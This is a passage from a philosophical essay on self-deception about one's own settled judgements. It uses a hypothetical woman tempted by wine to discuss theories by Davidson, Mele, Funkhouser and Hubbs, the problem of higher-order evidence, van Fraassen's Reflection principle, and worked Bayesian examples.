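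Researchers have replicated the effect in a variety of domains, although many questions remain open (Taya, Gupta and colleagues, 2014, *Manipulation Detection and Preference Alterations in a Choice Blindness Paradigm*). The effect also depends heavily on the procedure. *Depolarizing American voters*, which used political opinions, reports that participants corrected 12 per cent of the false answers on a paper survey altered by a magic trick, and 41 per cent in a computer-based experiment. The proposed explanation is that nobody expects answers on paper to change, so people who see strange answers in their own writing assume that these must be their real opinions. The computer procedure was less magical, and people are used to computers malfunctioning. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* also presents evidence from behaviour and pupil size that people detect some swaps without reporting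 them. If so, silence about a swap does not prove that someone has lost track of what she chose. Nadia has no false record in front of her, only a glass and an accurate memory of breakfast, so these figures do not measure the chance that she is wrong about herself.

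## Self-deception about what one has settled

Nadia gains a good deal by being wrong about her own opinion, unlike the participants in the experiments on belief change and choice blindness, who gained nothing. If a glass merely seems fine for tonight, she still knows that she will agree with her earlier judgement by the weekend, so drinking looks like a lapse even as she pours. Believing that she has changed her mind removes this discomfort, because she then sees no standing judgement for the glass to conflict with and can drink without feeling akratic.

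Adam Smith observed that we often purposely look away from whatever would make us judge ourselves unfavourably, because thinking ill of ourselves is so disagreeable (quoted in the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Ethics and Self-Deception*). But a belief may suit someone without that being why she holds it. Philosophers have long disagreed about how a motive could make someone believe something when she has the evidence against it.

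### Two paradoxes

When a car dealer deceives a buyer about a crash, he knows that the car has crashed and intends the buyer to think otherwise. If self-deception works the same way, with one person in both roles, it seems impossible. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes two paradoxes. In the static paradox, the self-deceiver must believe that something is false, as the deceiver, and that it is true, as the victim. In the dynamic paradox, she must get into that state by carrying out a plan to mislead herself, but such a plan can hardly work on someone who knows about it.

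The static paradox is milder than usual in Nadia's case. She has a settled judgement that she should not drink before work, and she falsely believes that she no longer thinks so. These do not contradict each other, because the judgement is about drinking and the belief is about what she thinks. Saying "I should not drink before work, but I don't believe that I should not" would be absurd, yet both halves of the sentence could be true. She would hold contradictory beliefs only if she also believed that she still held the judgement.

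The dynamic paradox applies to Nadia in full. If she set out to persuade herself that she had changed her mind, she would know that she hadn't. Some philosophers avoid this difficulty by describing deceptions that are spread over time. An official might destroy the records of his crime and forge others, forget that he did so, and a year later believe the forgeries. But Nadia has only the few minutes between finding the corkscrew and filling the glass, which is too little time to forget what she set out to do.

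### Davidson's divided mind

Davidson accepted that self-deceivers hold contradictory beliefs and that they intentionally do something to bring about the false one, such as attending only to the evidence in its favour. He thought the unwelcome belief motivates the welcome one and, in the strongest cases, sustains it. A person can hold both because a boundary in her mind separates them, and Davidson compared such a mind to "a brain suffering from a perhaps self-inflicted lobotomy". She never puts the two beliefs together, so she never believes an outright contradiction.

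On this account, Nadia believes on one side of the boundary that she still thinks she should not drink. That belief makes her uneasy about the bottle, so she looks for signs that she has changed her mind, and finds enough of them to believe on the other side that she has. The account would explain any strain she shows, such as a sudden wish to change the subject when the visitor mentions tomorrow's early start.

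It is less clear what the boundary is and who acts across it. Van Leeuwen (2013), in the *International Encyclopedia of Ethics*, points out that if one part of the mind really deceived another, it would have to aim to deceive, have its own belief about the truth, know what the other part already knew, and have a way of passing information to it. Mark Johnston complained that this makes the self-deceiver the victim of something like multiple personality. Krstić (2025), in *A Functional Analysis of Self-Deception*, objects that if one part of the self deceives another, nobody seems to deceive herself. Davidson denied that the parts were separate agents. But then he needs to explain how Nadia can intentionally bring about her belief without noticing what she is doing.

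The boundary would also be in an odd place in Nadia's mind. It should hide whatever suggests that she has not changed her mind, but she remembers breakfast well, and her mistake depends on that memory.

### Bias without an intention

Mele thinks that the paradoxes arise only because philosophers have modelled self-deception on the way people usually deceive each other. In an article in Humana.Mente's *Philosophy of Self-Deception* (2012), he restates four conditions that he had proposed as jointly sufficient for entering self-deception in acquiring a belief:

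1. The belief is false.
2. The person treats data that are relevant, or at least seem relevant, in a motivationally biased way.
3. This biased treatment causes the belief, and does so in the normal way and not by some freak route.
4. The data she possesses at the time support the opposite belief better.

Nadia can meet all of these conditions without intending to deceive herself or believing that her settled judgement is unchanged. She needs only a desire that affects how she treats her evidence. Mele later added the conditions that the person consciously believes there is a significant chance she is wrong, and that she reaches her belief by reflective reasoning that she wrongly thinks is well directed. Nadia may feel no such doubt and still be deceiving herself, because Mele claims that these conditions are sufficient for self-deception, not that every case meets them.

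Mele explains the bias partly by what people stand to lose by being wrong. Parents whose son is accused of treason would suffer far more from wrongly concluding that he was guilty than from wrongly concluding that he was innocent, so it takes little evidence to convince them of his innocence. The son's staff of intelligence agents, whose lives may depend on him, need far more evidence that he is innocent. At nine o'clock, Nadia would lose very little that evening by wrongly thinking that she had changed her mind, but if she wrongly thought that she had not, she would miss a glass of wine for nothing. If she had to drive a school bus at six the next morning, she would presumably want better evidence that she had changed her mind.

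The philosopher José Luis Bermúdez objects that people often have such a motive and do not deceive themselves. On plenty of evenings when the costs were much the same, Nadia has wanted wine but left the bottle closed, without deceiving herself about what she thinks. Mele's defenders reply that beliefs have too many causes for any theory to predict each case, and that those who believe in an intention to deceive must also explain why it forms on one evening and not another. This reply seems fair, but it means that the theory is better at explaining how Nadia could deceive herself than why she did so this Thursday.

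### From wanting a glass to reporting a change of mind

The process probably begins with what Nadia thinks about. According to Van Leeuwen, a desire makes evidence on one side pleasant to attend to and evidence on the other uncomfortable, so a self-deceiver's belief may fit a "teaspoon" of evidence while far more goes unexamined. Nadia remembers an evening in spring when she had a glass with her sister and woke up perfectly well. She has had hundreds of worse mornings, but thinking about them is unpleasant with the bottle open. From the evidence she does consider, she concludes that a glass is fine.

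She makes the mistake about herself when she uses the transparency method and gets a different answer from the one she reached at breakfast. The answers may differ because she has changed her mind or because she is tempted.

Her desire can bias her choice between these explanations too. Self-deceivers often demand much less evidence for the claim they like than for the alternative. Nadia may accept that she has changed her mind just because she feels sure, while demanding proof that she is merely tempted. She may also loosen the meaning of her words. Van Leeuwen describes people who do badly on a history test and stop counting knowledge of history as part of being erudite. People often use "change my mind" loosely, so Nadia can easily let it mean only "see it differently now". She then concludes that her old judgement is gone, which would follow only if she had used the words strictly.

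When she says aloud that she has changed her mind, the question seems closed, and she has less reason to go on thinking about it. No experiment has followed anyone through this whole sequence, but there is evidence that motives can influence what people conclude about themselves. Gibson (2020), in *Self-deception as omission*, cites research in which psychologists led people to believe that a trait such as extraversion was desirable, for example because it went with success in business. The participants then searched their memories in a biased way for evidence that they had the trait.

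### An error about oneself

Holton argued in 2001 that self-deceivers must be wrong about themselves, in particular about how they came to believe what they do, and that Mele's four conditions leave this out. Someone who cheerfully admits that she ignores certain evidence because it might upset a belief she cherishes may meet all four conditions. But she makes no mistake about herself, so Holton would call her wilfully ignorant, not self-deceived. Mele's later condition about reflective reasoning is partly an answer to this criticism.

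Nadia's case fits Holton's view well. If she said "I'm ignoring all those mornings because I want a drink", she would be admitting where her verdict came from, and she could hardly then call it a change of mind. Her belief that her settled judgement has changed depends on a further mistake about how she reached the new one. She thinks she weighed the reasons and found that they supported a different conclusion.

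Eric Funkhouser argues in *Do the self-deceived get what they want?* (2005) that self-deceivers fail to believe what they want to believe, and only form a false belief that they believe it. Hubbs retells his main example in *Self-Deceptive Resistance to Self-Knowledge* (2018). A wife has ample evidence that her husband is having an affair with a friend of hers. She laughs off her friends' concerns and says he is faithful, but avoids driving past the friend's house when his car might be there. Funkhouser infers from her driving that she believes he is unfaithful. On his view, she tells her friends otherwise because she wrongly thinks she believes he is faithful. Jordi Fernández holds a similar view, but also allows that people who simply acquire a biased belief about the world can be self-deceived.

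Nadia's condition closely resembles the one Funkhouser describes. She still believes that she should not drink before work, which is why she will decline her colleague's next invitation, but she falsely believes that she believes otherwise. Unlike the wife, she also sincerely judges the opposite in the moment, which makes her false belief about herself easier to understand.

Critics of Funkhouser say that if the wife does not really believe in her husband's fidelity, nobody has been deceived about it. This criticism does not affect Nadia's case, because she believes what she says about her own mind and is deceived about it. But Funkhouser's account cannot replace Mele's here. If self-deceivers never acquired the belief they wanted, Nadia would only believe that she believed she had changed her mind. This would add an unnecessary layer of belief and make her more like the woman whose remark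 is an excuse that she does not believe. It is simpler to say that Nadia acquires a false belief about her judgement through the sort of bias Mele describes.

### Deceiving oneself by function or by omission

Krstić thinks that Mele has described people who mislead themselves by mistake, and that misleading someone by mistake is not deception. One of Mele's examples is Sid, who loves his classmate Roz and takes her refusals as a sign that she is playing hard to get. Sid misreads the evidence but sincerely thinks he has read it correctly. Krstić compares Sid's mistake to that of a man in one of Austin's stories, who means to shoot his own donkey but shoots his neighbour's because he thinks it is his.

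Krstić proposes that behaviour is deceptive if its function is to mislead, whether or not anyone intends it to. Someone deceives herself when she does something with this function and it helps to mislead her. Suppose Nadia has a habit of turning her thoughts away from bad mornings whenever she wants a drink, and keeps the habit because it lets her misjudge them comfortably. The habit then plausibly has the function of misleading her. A single evening's inattention less clearly has that function. It does mislead her, but many things have effects that are not their function, and if she merely fails to think of the mornings because the wine is so attractive, she seems to be in Sid's position. On Krstić's view, then, we may need to know about Nadia's other evenings to know whether she deceives herself on this one.

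Gibson thinks self-deception lies in what a person fails to do after she acquires a belief. Many beliefs come to us automatically. If a bat and a ball cost $1.10 together and the bat costs a dollar more than the ball, most people immediately think that the ball costs ten cents. A little arithmetic shows that it costs five, but nobody has to do it. Similarly, the thought "I have changed my mind" may simply occur to Nadia. According to Gibson, she deceives herself if she believes it and intentionally omits to seek, recognise or appreciate the available evidence against it, her reasons for the omission derive from her desire that the belief be true, and the omission allows the belief to survive.

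This avoids the dynamic paradox, because Nadia never sets out to acquire a false belief, but only lets one stand. It also explains why we might blame her, since she could have asked what had changed since breakfast and chose not to. The word "intentionally" is harder to justify. If Nadia suspects what she would find, she seems to be half aware of the truth already, and if she suspects nothing, she may just not have thought of checking, like most people who say ten cents. Gibson answers that the desire must stop her from making an enquiry she would otherwise have made. If it struck her one evening that she no longer wanted to live in her flat, she would surely ask herself what had happened. She does not ask about the wine, and her desire for it explains the difference well.

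### The same mistake without a motive

Nadia could have the same false belief without a motive for it, for example if she is very tired and mistakes a passing lack of conviction for a new view. In an example from the philosopher David Patten, which Krstić reports, a smoker fails to notice that she is afraid of quitting and infers from her smoking that she must enjoy it. Nadia might make a similar honest mistake if she notices that she is already holding the corkscrew and infers that she must think a glass is fine. Patten counts the smoker as self-deceived, but under the definition used here she is self-deceived only if some motive or emotion, perhaps the fear itself, keeps her from seeing why she smokes.

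We can separate the two in a particular case by asking whether the person would have believed the same thing if she had nothing to gain by it. The answer may change during an evening. Mele points out that someone can form a belief through no fault of her own and become self-deceived later, by the way she keeps it. Nadia might be honestly confused by tiredness at nine and realise at half past nine that she needs sleep. If she dismisses that thought because the bottle is now open, her honest mistake has become self-deception.

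People can deceive themselves into believing something they don't want to be true. Philosophers call this "twisted" self-deception. An example is a jealous husband who becomes convinced of an affair on little evidence. Fear could affect a settled judgement in the same way. Suppose a man who has calmly decided to marry wakes at four in the morning and believes, to his misery, that he no longer thinks he should. Mele explains such beliefs by how strongly a person wants to avoid each possible error. This fits the man quite well if he fears a mistaken marriage so much more than a needless doubt that he takes a racing heart as enough evidence that he has changed his mind.

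Whether an error that lasts an hour counts as self-deception is disputable. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes a vegetarian whose judgement suddenly gives way to a craving for steak, and suggests that he is distracted and temporarily ignorant but probably not self-deceived, since self-deception usually lasts. But self-deception can begin in an instant. A philosopher may persuade himself that his article is excellent while he is still reading a rejection letter full of accurate criticism. It would be odd if whether he deceived himself that morning depended on whether he still believed it that evening. More importantly, the vegetarian differs from Nadia because he need not have any false belief about what he has settled.

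### Professing a judgement one has dropped

People also make the reverse error and go on professing a judgement they have given up. Suppose Ruth has maintained for years that parents should send their children to the local school. Her friends admire her for this view, and she thinks of it as part of who she is. Over the past two years she has stopped believing it. She reads the prospectuses of private schools, works out the fees, and no longer disapproves of parents who pay them. Yet she still argues sincerely for the local school at dinner.

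The philosopher Robert Audi's account of self-deception suits Ruth better than it suits Nadia. He holds that a self-deceiver unconsciously believes the truth and sincerely avows the opposite without believing it. Funkhouser would add that Ruth believes that she believes what she says. In either case, Ruth no longer holds her old judgement but still describes herself as holding it, whereas Nadia still holds hers but does not acknowledge it in her account of herself.

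Nadia could end up like Ruth. Van Leeuwen imagines Bob, who gets drunk most nights but is occasionally sober. Bob treats the sober nights as the pattern and the drunken ones as exceptions, so he believes he has no drinking problem. If Nadia drank on most Thursdays and planned her Fridays around it, she might still say "I don't drink before work" and count each glass as a lapse from a rule she no longer accepted. This would flatter her, because having high standards and occasionally falling short looks better than having lowered them.

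An observer could easily mistake this Nadia for Sam, because both say that they should not drink and then drink. But Sam's judgement still affects him, for example by making him regret the evening or plan the next one differently, while Nadia's no longer affects her. So when someone's words and conduct conflict, we cannot assume that the older judgement is always the one they really hold.

### Reasoning one's way to an exception

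Nadia may reason a good deal while deceiving herself. Kant described this danger in the *Groundwork of the Metaphysics of Morals* (1785). He thought that people naturally tend to argue against the strict laws of duty, to doubt that they are valid, or at least that they are so strict, and to make them fit better with what they want. He adds later that when we break a moral law, we don't usually want everyone to be free to break it. We want the law to stand, with an exception for ourselves or just for this once.

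Kant was writing about morality, and Nadia's rule is mostly a matter of prudence, but she can argue with it in the same two ways. If she doubts how strict it is, she can make Ainslie's exception for tonight, or tell herself that Schwenkler's small glass does not really count. If she doubts whether it is valid at all, she has a reason to think that she has changed her mind. Although an exception is the more modest claim, someone who has already allowed herself several finds a new opinion easier to respect, because she has learned to recognize exceptions.

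In *Rationalization is rational* (2019), the psychologist Fiery Cushman defends rationalisation, at least as a general practice. He describes people who act, then invent the beliefs and desires that would have made the action rational, and often adjust their real beliefs and desires to match. He calls the result a useful fiction. It is a fiction because habit, instinct or a social norm produced the action, not the invented reasons. It is useful because these influences can contain true beliefs and useful desires that the person has never put into words, and inventing reasons makes this information available to her later reasoning.

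Arpaly's chemistry student could benefit in this way. If Emily walked out of the laboratory one afternoon and then told herself that the work had never suited her, she would be inventing the explanation, but it would be true, and she had missed it through years of careful review. Nadia has less to learn from her craving, which reflects how pleasant wine has been within minutes of drinking it and very little of how she feels the next morning. Even if rationalising is useful in general, it may not be useful when the underlying impulse is a poor guide.

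There is a further danger if people adopt the reasons they invent. If Nadia explains the glass by saying that she had been too rigid, she may remember her rigidity the following Thursday as something she had discovered. Each invented reason would then support the next, and a few evenings' inventions could replace a judgement based on two years of mornings. Cushman's theory also concerns explanations that come after an action, whereas Nadia says that she has changed her mind before she drinks. The theory would apply to her most naturally if she had already begun to open the bottle without thinking and was explaining that.

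### Why the correct explanation fails to persuade

Suppose the visitor tells Nadia, "You only think you've changed your mind because you want the wine." If she accepts this, the deception is probably over, though she may still drink, as Sam does. But she will often reject it. Hubbs thinks theories of self-deception have neglected this resistance. He discusses a man from a pop song who believes, against all the evidence, that an old acquaintance once loved him and may do so again. A wise friend explains that he believes it because the truth would hurt too much. The man replies that he believes it because it is true. He is now wrong both about her feelings and about why he believes in them.

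Hubbs argues that the usual theories explain the second error badly. Avoiding a particular explanation of one's own belief takes some sophistication, so it is hard to see how bias alone could produce it, or how someone could do it intentionally while sincerely denying it. Funkhouser's account has a different problem. He infers from the wife's detours that she believes her husband is having an affair. By the same reasoning, if she avoids the thought that she has no good grounds for claiming to believe in her husband, she must believe that she has none, which contradicts what Funkhouser says about her.

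Hubbs's own explanation is that self-deceivers confuse two kinds of satisfaction. One is the satisfaction of understanding something, such as the solution to a detective story. The other, which he calls "thumotic", from *thumos*, the Greek word for spirit, comes from seeing oneself as esteemed or wanted. Both can feel pleasant in much the same way. The man enjoys the thought that she loves him, mistakes this pleasure for a sense that the thought is right, and so presumes he has good grounds for it. He never treats this presumption as a hypothesis to test, so the friend's explanation seems to him simply false. The reasons he then offers add some real intellectual satisfaction and make the belief even harder to give up.

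Some of Nadia's relief on Thursday is only relief about the wine, which Hubbs would class with the appetites. But she may also like to think of herself as someone who can revise a rule rather than someone who cannot keep it. This satisfaction is thumotic, and it comes just as a question that was bothering her seems to have been answered. She could easily mistake the end of the conflict for the end of an enquiry. The idea is plausible, although it rests on a disputed theory of emotion and nobody has measured whether the two satisfactions feel as similar as Hubbs's account requires. Nor does Nadia's denial prove that she deceives herself. If she had really worked out that late nights were to blame, she would rightly reject the visitor's explanation just as firmly.

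Far fewer philosophers have asked how people come out of self-deception than how they get into it. Orlandi (2020) answers this question in *Undeceiving Ourselves* with a theory in which self-deceived people violate standards of evidence that they currently hold. If a colleague with a hand on the bottle told Nadia that he had changed his mind about drinking before work, she would want to know why before she believed him. She does not ask the same of herself, but she could do so without learning a new standard.

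Orlandi distinguishes merely ceasing to be deceived from a desirable way out of self-deception, which begins in reflection and leaves the person better able to avoid the same error in future. She finds limits in accounts that attribute recovery to a shift in feelings or to stronger incentives outweighing the old ones. If the wine had gone off and Nadia lost her appetite for it, she might stop believing that she had changed her mind, but she would be no better able to avoid the same mistake the following Thursday. To do better, she would have to apply her own standards to her belief while she still wanted the wine, and if Hubbs is right, she already feels that the belief meets them.

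## Is there a standpoint from which the change can be checked?

If Nadia is to hold her belief that she has changed her mind to her usual standards, she has to do so at some time and in some state. A standpoint, in this sense, is the time, the state and the body of evidence from which someone assesses a judgement. At nine on Thursday, Nadia's standpoint includes an open bottle. On Friday it may include a headache and some guilt. A sceptic could argue from this that she can never find out whether she changed her mind:

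1. Every check on whether Nadia has changed her mind is itself a judgement that someone makes at some time.
2. If she makes it while the wine tempts her, the temptation may distort it too.
3. If she makes it at another time, it expresses only how things seem to her then, so it is one more momentary judgement.
4. So no check is neutral.
5. Only a neutral check could tell her whether she has changed her mind.

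The first premise is true, but it applies to every kind of checking. Someone who measures a table also makes a judgement at a particular time, and nobody concludes that its length is unknowable. If there is a fact at nine o'clock about what Nadia would think after half an hour out of the kitchen, she can look for evidence of it at nine, on Friday or a month later.

The second premise is only that temptation may distort a check, and it probably distorts some checks much more than others. The open bottle makes two years of bad mornings seem less important to Nadia, but it is unlikely to make her forget that it is Thursday, that the bottle is open or that she wants some wine. She can reason from these facts, although her motive may also affect her conclusions.

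People can even distrust a judgement while they are making it. Hinchman (2007), in *Judging as Inviting Self-Trust*, describes a hiker who loses a leaf-covered trail just after hearing wonderful news. She judges that the trail is to the right and is ready to charge off that way, but she can see that her mood makes her a poor judge. Hinchman thinks that if she distrusts her judgement and stays where she is, she judges where the trail is without believing it. He allows this only when she has no complaint about her reasoning but wonders whether she had enough evidence to stop deliberating. If she suspected that she had weighed the evidence badly, she would just be deliberating again.

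Nadia could take this attitude at nine. A glass seems fine to her, and she finds nothing wrong with her reasons for thinking so, but she can still doubt whether this is a good time to settle the question. One might object that the hiker has only an inclination to judge, not a judgement she distrusts. Either way, she can check herself without first getting rid of her mood.

The third premise depends on an ambiguity. A judgement made at a particular moment need not depend on that moment. If Nadia thinks on Friday that she never changed her mind, and would have thought so on other days too, her judgement expresses a standing view. But it could instead be a product of Friday's headache. So the sceptic is right that a later judgement is not better merely because it is later, and Nadia needs another reason to prefer it.

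### Dreaming and drunkenness

Descartes raised a similar doubt about dreaming. People who are dreaming usually cannot tell that they are, so he concluded, for a time, that he could not tell that he was awake. The philosopher Bernard Williams replied that this does not follow, because someone who cannot distinguish dreaming from waking while he dreams may still be able to do so while he is awake.

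Leite (2009) argues in *Austin, Dreams, and Skepticism* that someone in a good state can tell which state he is in, even though someone in a bad state may be bound to think he is in the good one. A drunk man may slur his words and be completely convinced that he is speaking clearly, while a sober man can hear that his own speech is clear. The drunk man's conviction gives the sober man no reason to doubt his own ears, because drink has spoiled the ability the drunk man would need to notice his condition.

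If temptation is like this, Nadia may be unable to tell at nine that her judgement has only shifted, but well able to tell on Friday. Williams's reply doesn't establish which state is the good one, though. At nine Nadia might say she is relaxed and sensible now and was tense and prim at breakfast, in which case she would regard the evening as the sober state and the morning as the drunken one.

Leite uses ordinary knowledge about dreams to tell dreaming from waking. Austin thought everyone knows how dreams differ from waking life. For example, they contain few smells, and things tend to happen to the dreamer without his doing much. Leite adds that dreams lack a full "backstory", an account of how the dreamer came to be where he is. Thomas Hobbes had objected that a man could dream that his dream fits with his past. Leite replies that a dreamer may feel *convinced* that everything fits, but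 does not have a detailed history in mind. Someone who can recount such a history therefore has good grounds to think he is awake. Leite also thinks we may rely on what we know about dreams unless someone gives us a good reason to set that knowledge aside.

Nadia has comparable knowledge about wine. She knows that people who want a drink tend to find reasons for having one, and she still knows this at nine. So although her evening and morning judgements about the glass differ, she accepts at both times that the evening one is more likely to be wrong. This is a better reason to prefer the morning judgement than the fact that it came later, and she can appreciate it in the evening as well as the morning. Leite's reply to Hobbes is also useful to her, because it is much easier to feel convinced that she has reconsidered than to recount how she did it.

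This agreement is not always available. The man who wakes at four, afraid that he no longer wants to marry, may think that fear has finally made him honest and that his daytime calm is a way of avoiding the truth. During the day he thinks the reverse. He then regards whichever state he is in as the good one, so Williams's reply gives no way to choose between them.

Marušić (2016), in *Asymmetry arguments*, concludes that this kind of reply works against doubts about dreaming but fails against the possibility of being a brain in a vat, fed false experiences by a computer. A plausible reason is that a brain in a vat might reason as well as anyone and still be wrong about everything around it, and nothing in its experience would ever reveal the mistake. Temptation is more like dreaming, because it affects how well Nadia weighs her evidence for an hour or two, and afterwards she can weigh the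 same evidence again.

The good state may arrive too late. *The internal problem of dreaming* (2008) suggests that we can identify dreams by their lack of coherence, at least with hindsight. Nadia can look back on Thursday only after she has drunk the wine, although she can still apply the lesson the following week.

### Neutral or only partly independent

The sceptic's last premise, that only a neutral check would do, is stricter than the standard we apply to checks elsewhere. A bookkeeper who has added a column of figures from top to bottom may check the total by adding from bottom to top. The second sum is not neutral, since the same person does it with the same grasp of arithmetic and perhaps the same hard-to-read figures. It is still worth doing, because a slip in carrying a digit is unlikely to recur in a way that produces the same wrong total.

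A check on a judgement is useful if it would probably have come out differently had the judgement been wrong. Ludwig Wittgenstein's example of a useless check is a man who buys several copies of the morning paper to make sure that what it says is true. Nadia does much the same if she asks herself again at five past nine whether she has changed her mind. If she asks after half an hour in another room, the bottle has less influence on her answer, and by breakfast it has much less. None of these checks is neutral, because she is the same person throughout and may have the same blind spots about alcohol at all hours, but some are much more informative than others.

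The sceptic may answer that Nadia has to judge how independent a check is, and that this judgement needs checking in turn. That is true, and it means she can never eliminate doubt, but neither can the bookkeeper. If someone thinks that the distortion in her judgement at nine also affects her judgement at breakfast, we can reasonably ask what would carry it over.

### The pilot's fuel

An example from the philosopher Adam Elga has become the standard illustration of higher-order evidence. A pilot flying alone in an unpressurised plane works out from the fuel gauge, the distance and the rate of consumption that she can reach an airfield with half an hour's fuel to spare. Then she notices her altitude. Pilots at that height often run short of oxygen, which makes them bad at simple arithmetic even though they feel clear-headed.

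The pilot's altitude is evidence about how well she is reasoning, not about how far the fuel will take her. It is like the evidence Fran gets by changing her mind every day about Amelia Earhart. Even if the pilot has enough oxygen and her arithmetic is correct, most people think she should become much less confident of reaching the airfield, because she cannot tell that she is all right. Repeating the calculation would not help much, since a lack of oxygen would affect the second attempt as well.

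David Christensen explains this with a principle he calls Independence. A person assessing a challenge to one of her beliefs should not rely on the reasoning behind that belief. Otherwise the pilot could argue that she has enough fuel and calculated that she does, so she must have calculated correctly and is evidently getting enough oxygen. Philosophers call this bootstrapping. Nadia would be doing it if she told herself that a glass is fine and she judges that it is, so the wine cannot have affected her judgement.

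Independence requires Nadia to set aside much less than the sceptic wants. The pilot sets aside her sum but can still use the altimeter and her training. Nadia would set aside her reasons for thinking a glass is fine. To be fair to her evening judgement, she might also set aside the bad mornings, since her two judgements differ on how much those mornings matter. She would still know that the bottle is open, that she wants a drink, and that people in this position often make judgements about drinking which they later abandon. She can consider these facts at nine, and they favour her morning judgement without her having to assume that it is correct.

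It is not always clear how much reasoning to set aside. If a shortage of oxygen could also make the pilot misread her altimeter, she would have little left to rely on. Nadia would be in the same position if temptation affected everything she thought, but wine usually affects a person's judgement about wine before it affects her ability to tell the time.

Maria Lasonen-Aarnio objects to the idea that higher-order evidence takes away a person's justification. If the pilot added up the figures correctly, they support her conclusion just as strongly as they did before she looked at the altimeter. A further rule might require her to stop relying on a calculation when she has evidence that she botched it. But she could also have evidence that she botched the application of that rule, and the same problem arises for any rule added to fix it. Lasonen-Aarnio argues that at some point following the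 correct rule must be enough, whatever evidence the person has about whether she is following it. It is then hard to explain why following the correct rule was not enough at the start.

As Agolli (2026) describes in *Can an AI Agent Be Epistemically Akratic?*, Lasonen-Aarnio agrees that there is something wrong with a pilot who ignores the warning. She explains this by the pilot's dispositions, meaning how the pilot tends to respond across many cases. Because most such warnings are right, someone who keeps her beliefs regardless of warnings will do worse than someone who gives up her beliefs when warned. It would be better still to ignore only the misleading warnings, but Lasonen-Aarnio thinks people cannot normally do this. She compares this to climbers double-checking their equipment. A climber who checked only when she had made a mistake would need to be sensitive to a mistake she had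 failed to notice.

Nadia's situation is simpler than the pilot's in one way. The bottle is higher-order evidence about whether a glass is fine, but she is also asking whether her settled judgement has changed, and the bottle is ordinary evidence about that. A glass could seem fine to her because she has changed her mind or because a bottle is open. Even someone who agrees with Lasonen-Aarnio about the pilot can therefore accept that the open bottle makes it less likely that Nadia has changed her mind, much as a hot radiator under a thermometer that reads high makes it less likely that the whole room is warm.

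### Deferring to a later self

If some standpoints are better than others, we need to know when a person should defer to what she will think at another time. In 1984 Bas van Fraassen proposed a principle, called Reflection, on which she should always defer to her future opinions. In symbols, where *P*₀ is her present degree of confidence and *P*₁ is her later one,

*P*₀(*A* | *P*₁(*A*) = *r*) = *r*.

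Supposing she will later be confident of *A* to degree *r*, she should be confident of it to that degree now. For example, if she is certain that tomorrow she will be 90 per cent confident of rain at the weekend, she should be 90 per cent confident of it today.

One argument for Reflection is that people who violate it can lose money whatever happens. Let *A* be the claim that a glass on Thursday evening would do Nadia no harm on Friday. On Wednesday she is 10 per cent confident of *A*, but knows she will be 90 per cent confident by Thursday evening. She would think it fair to sell, for $1 on Wednesday, a ticket that pays $10 if *A* is true, and to buy an identical ticket for $9 on Thursday evening. The two tickets cancel out, so she loses $8.

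Christensen showed that this argument proves too much. He imagined a drug that makes people confident that they can fly. Reflection requires someone who knows she has just swallowed it to become confident now that she will soon be able to fly, but she should not. He also pointed out that a bookmaker could make the same sort of profit from a husband and wife who disagree, by betting with each of them separately, and nobody would infer that either spouse is irrational. Nadia's loss of $8 likewise shows that her Wednesday and Thursday opinions differ and that a bookmaker can exploit the difference, but not that Wednesday's opinion is the one at fault.

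R. A. Briggs showed that, given some idealising assumptions, Reflection follows from the ordinary rules of probability if the person is certain that she will revise her opinions correctly in the light of true evidence. When she is not certain of this, Briggs replaces Reflection with a principle that subtracts the distortion she expects. Nadia, for example, might expect the bottle to add about 75 percentage points to her confidence that a glass is harmless. Her confidence on Wednesday, on the supposition that she will be 90 per cent confident on Thursday, should then be about 15 per cent.

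By the same argument, Nadia has reason at nine to defer to the judgement she will make on Friday morning. She will still remember what she remembers now, she will also know how things seem when the bottle is closed, and she has no particular reason to expect her judgement to be as distorted then as it is now. If she expects to think on Friday that she never changed her mind, she should think so already. The weak point is her forecast, because she makes it in the evening, and Loewenstein's research suggests that during a craving people expect their present preferences to last.

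### How much one evening can show

An invented example shows how much the standpoint matters. Suppose that, before anyone opens a bottle, there is a 5 per cent chance that Nadia's settled view has changed. If it has, there is a 90 per cent chance that a glass before work will seem fine to her on a given occasion. If it has not, that chance is 60 per cent when she is tempted and 5 per cent when she is not.

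Over 1,000 tempted evenings of this kind, her view would have changed on 50, and a glass would seem fine on 45 of those. A glass would also seem fine on 570 of the 950 evenings when her view was unchanged. So her view would have changed on only 45 of the 615 evenings when a glass seemed fine, or about 7 per cent. Without temptation, a glass would seem fine on only 47 or 48 of the 950 evenings when her view was unchanged, and its seeming fine would raise the probability of a change to about 49 per cent.

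The strength of the experience as evidence depends on how many times more likely it is if her view has changed than if it has not. By Bayes's theorem, she should multiply her initial odds of a change, 1 to 19, by that number.

| What happens | Probability of a change beforehand | Chance of this if her view has changed | Chance of this if it has not | Ratio | Probability of a change afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
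| A glass seems fine while she is tempted | 5% | 90% | 60% | 1.5 | 7% |
| A glass seems fine while she is not tempted | 5% | 90% | 5% | 18 | 49% |
| After the tempted evening, it still seems fine next morning | 7% | 90% | 5% | 18 | 59% |
| After the tempted evening, it no longer seems fine next morning | 7% | 10% | 95% | 0.11 | 0.8% |

On these figures, the experience at nine is only very weak evidence that she has changed her mind, because she would probably have had it anyway. Her calm judgement on Friday morning is far more informative. If drinking before work still seems fine then, the probability that she has changed her mind rises from 7 to about 59 per cent, and if it does not, the probability falls below 1 per cent. Even the higher figure leaves the question about evenly balanced, because people seldom give up a judgement they have held for two years. Neither standpoint is neutral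 or certain, but Friday's judgement is still informative, so the sceptic's demand for neutrality is unnecessary.

The calculation for the morning assumes that, once we fix whether Nadia's view has changed, the way a glass seemed on Thursday makes no difference to how likely it is to seem fine on Friday. That could easily be false. If she drank the wine and wants to excuse it, drinking before work might have a 30 per cent chance of seeming fine on Friday even though her view had not changed. The ratio would then fall from 18 to 3, and the probability of a change would rise to only about 19 per cent.

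These figures also agree with Reflection. At nine there is about an 11 per cent chance that a glass will still seem fine in the morning, in which case she should then be 59 per cent confident of a change. There is an 89 per cent chance that it will not, in which case she should be 0.8 per cent confident. The average of these two confidence levels, weighted by their chances, is 7 per cent, which is how confident she should already be at nine.

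Nadia may misjudge all of this while she is tempted. If she doesn't notice that the bottle is affecting her, she will use 5 per cent where she should use 60, and conclude that the chance of a change is 49 per cent. If she also decides that she has been doubting her rule for weeks, and starts from 20 per cent, she will get 82 per cent. Her arithmetic would be correct in both cases, but applying Bayes's theorem correctly doesn't help if temptation has distorted her estimates. She would do better with numbers she had estimated on another day.

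### Believing against one's own assessment

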